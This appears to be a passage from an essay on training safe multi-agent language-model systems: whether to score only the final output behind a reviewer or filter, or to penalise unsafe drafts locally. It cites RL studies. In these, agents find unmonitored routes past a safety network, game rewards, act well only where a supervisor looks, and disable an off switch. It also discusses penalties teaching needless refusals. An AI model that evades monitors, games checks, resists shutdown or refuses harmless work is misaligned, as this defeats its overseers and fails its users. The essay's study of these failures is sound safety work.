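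An agent that gains from unsafe behaviour may also learn forms of it that the system doesn't catch. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports an example from the video game Road Runner. A human watched an agent play for about four and a half hours and blocked catastrophic actions, which in this game meant losing a life on the first level. A neural network trained to imitate the human's decisions then took over. The agent was also penalised for each blocked action. But dying at the right moment let it repeat the level and collect more points. The network blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It went to the top right corner of the screen and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The network failed to block this, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The penalty didn't help, because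 it applied only to actions that the network caught. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the network's training labels and retrained it, which cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

Other agents may also read an unsafe output before the reviewer removes it. This is how almost half of the agents in one of Pan and colleagues' systems could behave unsafely while about 3% of its results were harmful. The global reward reflects the damage if the output leads another agent to spoil the final answer, but not if it only exposes a patient's record to an agent that doesn't need it. A false instruction can also stay in shared memory and cause harm in a later task. That task's score then falls, but training attributes the drop to what the agents wrote during that task.

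Some outputs are actions, such as sending an email, that take effect before a reviewer reads the agent's report. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that when one model delegated hazardous tasks to another with simulated tools, the second model often made a malicious tool call. In such cases, the reviewer cleans up the report without catching the harm. A grader could also inspect the final state of the environment, such as the contents of a database. But if an agent gives itself access to a private folder, copies a file and then removes the access, the final permissions are the same as before.

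### The case for judging only the system

People use the whole system rather than the drafter directly, so a developer can reasonably say that only the system's safety matters. A system can be unsafe even if its parts are safe, as the sepsis programs from Srinivasan and colleagues' teams showed, and it can be safe even if some parts are not. Layered protection is meant to let one part fail without causing an accident. If each reviewer independently catches 95% of unsafe passages, adding a second would reduce the worse drafter's harmful outputs from 1.5% to 0.075%. Making the drafter thirty times safer and keeping one reviewer would give a similar rate, 0.05%, but adding a reviewer may be much easier.

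The same reasoning supports grading only the end state. A good answer can begin as a poor draft, and there are often many acceptable ways to reach it. Penalizing the draft treats it as if it had been published. *Evo-MARL* scored only the final response in training and still made its systems safer.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove a strong version of this position. A *safety filter* is a program that checks each action an agent proposes and replaces it if necessary. If the agent proposes action *a* in state *s*, the action that it carries out is φ(*s*, *a*). Oh and colleagues count an action as safe if it keeps the agent among the states from which it can avoid failure forever. They call the filter *perfect* if

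- φ(*s*, *a*) is safe for every proposal *a*, and
- φ(*s*, *a*) = *a* whenever *a* is already safe.

The agent's reward, *r*(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)), depends only on the action it carries out after filtering. According to a theorem by Oh and colleagues, an agent that learns to do as well as possible behind a perfect filter performs as well as the best agent that never proposes anything unsafe, provided the filter stays in place. This holds because the filter turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves every safe action available. On Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, they recorded no safety violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of agents without a filter.

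Under these conditions a safety term in the reward is unnecessary, and it could interfere with the task. For this reason, *FAITH* (2026) trains the agent on the task reward alone, with a filter to catch unsafe outputs. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar benefit, which is that the agent can focus on its task instead of learning to avoid danger by trial and error.

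But the theorem does not guarantee that the agent is safe on its own. Under the reward formula, a safe proposal and an unsafe one earn the same reward if they lead to the same φ(*s*, *a*). An agent that proposes something unsafe at every step can therefore be optimal, as long as the filter turns each proposal into the best safe action. The theorem is compatible with the second premise. In Oh and colleagues' setting, the unsafe proposals do no harm because the filter is perfect and is never removed.

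*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots behind a filter, treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical. It also describes how the habit can fade without any penalty. The robots experience the consequences of each correction during training, so they learn strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. In the running example, this corresponds to a negative task gain *g*. If deleting the dangerous passage leaves a gap in the answer, an unsafe draft scores lower than a safe one even with a perfect reviewer, so the global reward alone trains the drafter to be safe.

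Reviewers of text are far from perfect in Oh and colleagues' sense. A robot's designers can sometimes use a model of its motion to calculate which states are recoverable, but nobody has a comparable model of dangerous advice. The calculation with two reviewers also assumes that their mistakes are independent. If both have the blind spot described above, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed, and harmful outputs stay at 1.5%.

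### What an agent learns behind a filter

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) studied a filter called a *shield*, which they computed in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. In one example, a water tank can hold 100 litres. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds, so the shield prevents the agent from opening it when the tank contains more than 93 litres.

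When the shield replaces an action, the training program still needs a reward for the agent's original proposal. One option that Alshiekh and colleagues describe is to give the proposal the reward that the replacement earned, as a shared reward does for a masked draft. They expect that unsafe actions can then easily become part of the agent's best policy. The other option is to penalize the proposal, which corresponds to a local score. Even then, they see no guarantee that the agent will stop proposing unsafe actions, so they keep the shield on after training in both cases.

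*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) measured how agents perform when their shield is removed. The agents played a two-player version of the game Snake, in which a snake wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off its opponent. The shield blocked moves with too high a risk of collision. Some agents learned nothing about the blocked moves, while others lost 100 points for each one. The table shows how many of 1,000 games the agents won after training with a reward that encouraged risky play. The strict shield blocked moves with even a small risk, and the permissive one allowed much more risk.

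| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked moves | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield, penalty for blocked moves | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the four agents play almost equally well. With it off, the agent trained with a shield but no penalty wins 172 fewer games than the agent trained without a shield. Adding the penalty during training with the strict shield recovers 78 of those games. Wins are an imperfect measure of safety, because an agent can also lose when its opponent eats faster. But Könighofer and colleagues also turned the shield off at regular intervals during training to count collisions, and the agent trained without a shield again did best.

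This supports the second premise, since a filter that looks harmless in the system's results can leave the agent much less safe on its own. It also shows a limit of local penalties. The agent without a shield learned from its own crashes, each of which lost it the game and 100 points. Könighofer and colleagues suspect that agents learned less from the penalty because it was given for moves that might lead to a crash some steps later. A judge of drafts can do better because the dangerous passage is already in the text. In the same study, a more cautious agent had clearly fewer collisions after training with the strict shield and the penalty, but not with the permissive shield.

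These agents started with no training, so the shield kept them from learning to avoid danger. A language model usually starts with some safety training, so the comparable risk is that a drafter keeps an unsafe habit, or drifts into one, because the habit doesn't lower its reward.

Saunders and colleagues got a better result in the game Pong, where they penalized the agent for moving its paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which they counted as a catastrophe. The trained agent attempted this only about once in 80 games, but it never stopped completely. When the researchers froze its weights, the rate fell from 0.012 to 0.003 attempts per game, and to zero if the agent also always took the action it rated most probable. This suggests *catastrophic forgetting*, in which later training erases something a model learned earlier. An agent that rarely makes a mistake rarely receives the penalty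 that would reinforce what it learned. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic move varied from one in a billion to three in ten. A developer who relies on a local penalty should therefore keep it for as long as training continues and test the final weights.

The penalty doesn't replace the filter either. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received the penalty but could still carry out catastrophic actions. The agents mostly learned to avoid these actions, but their catastrophe rate didn't seem to approach zero in any of the three games.

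Robots provide the most encouraging evidence that an agent can learn to do without its filter. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot in simulation with a filter that changed unsafe movements only as much as needed to make them safe, and a reward that favoured safe proposals. They then removed the filter, and the real robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs safely. They argue that an agent trained with only a filter may never internalize the safety constraint, while one trained with only a safety reward can act unsafely while it learns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that an agent may come to rely on a filter during training, and suggests having the agent learn from the filter's corrections too. The robot's safety reward came from a formula for the boundary between safe and unsafe positions. Developers have no such formula for text, so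 a drafter may not learn as much from a judge's verdicts.

The second premise is most plausible when the reviewer catches nearly every unsafe passage during training and its corrections don't lower the score. It is less plausible if the reviewer often misses unsafe passages or if removing them makes the answer worse, because the global reward then discourages unsafe drafts by itself.

### Agents that ignore corrections and agents that exploit them

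The learning algorithm matters too. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) introduces a small game in which a supervisor can replace an agent's action. The agent chooses to work in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. In the simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the scoring earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. When the agent enters reality, the supervisor checks whether it would exploit the flaw if it were in the simulation, and if so, ends the episode with a score of −3.

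Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms 100 times each, and each algorithm behaved the same way in every run. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules of the game.

| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploits the flaw | tries to exploit the flaw | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits the flaw | tries to exploit the flaw | −2.6 |
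| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits the flaw | tries to exploit the flaw | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | completes the task | exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa estimate an action's value as if the supervisor never corrects the agent, so the agent keeps trying to exploit the flaw in reality and the supervisor stops it every time. Empirical Sarsa accounts for corrections to later actions but not to the current one, and its agent learns to stay in the simulation, where the supervisor doesn't intervene. Evolution strategies test variations of the agent and favour those that earn the most. The resulting agent behaves well in the simulation, which satisfies the supervisor, and then exploits the flaw in reality. An honest agent that completed the task in both places would average 1.8.

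Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest scores may be the best ones to have, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. In a second game, the agents that ignored corrections also left their own off switch alone, while the other two kinds disabled it. But in a third game, the same agents drank whisky that made many of their later moves random, while the agents that took account of changes to their actions avoided it.

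Language model training probably resembles evolution strategies in this respect. On average, its updates follow the gradient of the system's expected reward with the reviewer in place, so the drafter adapts to the reviewer's corrections. This comparison is an inference from the mathematics, since Langlois and Everitt didn't test this kind of training. If it is right, training strengthens the unsafe habit when the task gain exceeds the reviewer's miss rate, and the second premise understates the problem in that case.

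The comparison is also relevant to the third premise. A local judge is another supervisor, and the agent that received the highest reward in the game behaved well only where the supervisor looked. If a judge reads every draft during training, the drafter can exploit only the problems the judge fails to notice.

### What a local penalty costs

A developer can limit the share of unsafe drafts instead of choosing a fixed penalty. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe a standard method for this, which changes the penalty λ as training proceeds:

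λ ← λ + α × (share of unsafe drafts − limit)

Here α sets the size of each change. The penalty rises while the drafter exceeds the limit and falls while it is below the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret a high λ to mean that the agent gives up a lot of reward to stay within the limit.

In the earlier case of a 95% reviewer and a task gain of 0.1, unsafe drafts score 1.05 on average and safe ones score 1. With a 1% limit on unsafe drafts, the penalty that balances the two is 0.05. Without the limit, the drafter would write only unsafe drafts and average 1.05. With it, the drafter averages 1.0005, or about 0.05 points less per request. The limit is worth this loss if the average unsafe draft does more than 0.05 points of harm that the global reward omits. The acceptable loss in the third premise therefore depends on the size of the risk in the first.

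The developer's score may not include everything that users lose. A local safety score can also teach a drafter to refuse harmless requests, especially if training doesn't reward helpfulness as well. Könighofer and colleagues found a similar problem in the game Snake. Their strict shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of collision, which gave the opponent time to win.

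Suppose a local penalty reduces unsafe drafts from 30% to 1% but makes the drafter refuse another 3% of requests, all of them harmless. That is 300 extra refusals in 10,000 requests. The number of harmful outputs the penalty prevents depends on the reviewer.

| Reviewer | Harmful outputs prevented | Extra refusals for each one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,900 | 0.1 |
| Catches 95% | 145 | 2.1 |
| Catches 99.9%, but is missing 1% of the time | 32 | 9.4 |
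| Catches 99.9% | 2.9 | 103 |
| Perfect and always present | 0 | no benefit |

The penalty adds the same number of refusals in every row, but it prevents fewer harmful outputs as the reviewer improves. A hundred refusals may be acceptable to prevent one set of instructions for a toxic gas, while nine may be too many to prevent a rude remark. A good reviewer's availability also matters. If a reviewer catches 99.9% of unsafe passages but is missing 1% of the time, about ten times as many harmful outputs get through because it is absent as because it makes a mistake. These figures count only harm that reaches the user as text. Counting leaks between agents and tool calls that take effect at once would make the penalty more valuable in every row.

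A local score also requires examples of unsafe drafts, which become harder to find as the drafter improves. For Pong, Saunders and colleagues needed about 120 labelled catastrophes. At the start of training, one observation in 166 was catastrophic and a human took 0.8 seconds to label each observation, so labelling took a little over four hours. After the agent learned to avoid catastrophes, the rate fell to about one in 100,000, and collecting the same number would have taken 110 days. For the two drafters, finding 120 unsafe drafts means reading about 400 drafts if 30% are unsafe and 12,000 if 1% are. A developer should therefore collect examples for the judge and the reviewer before the penalty makes unsafe drafts rare.

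How the developer plans to use the drafter largely determines which row of the table applies. If the developer will publish the drafter's weights, anybody can run it without a reviewer, so even a penalty with fairly large drawbacks is easy to justify. If the drafter will only write text inside one product, where a reliable reviewer must approve each draft, the case for a penalty is weak unless the drafts themselves do harm. Even when the case is weak, the developer can score a sample of drafts and keep the scores out of training. That reveals a drafter that is unsafe 30% of the time before anybody removes the reviewer, without rewarding the drafter for writing unsafe passages that the judge misses.
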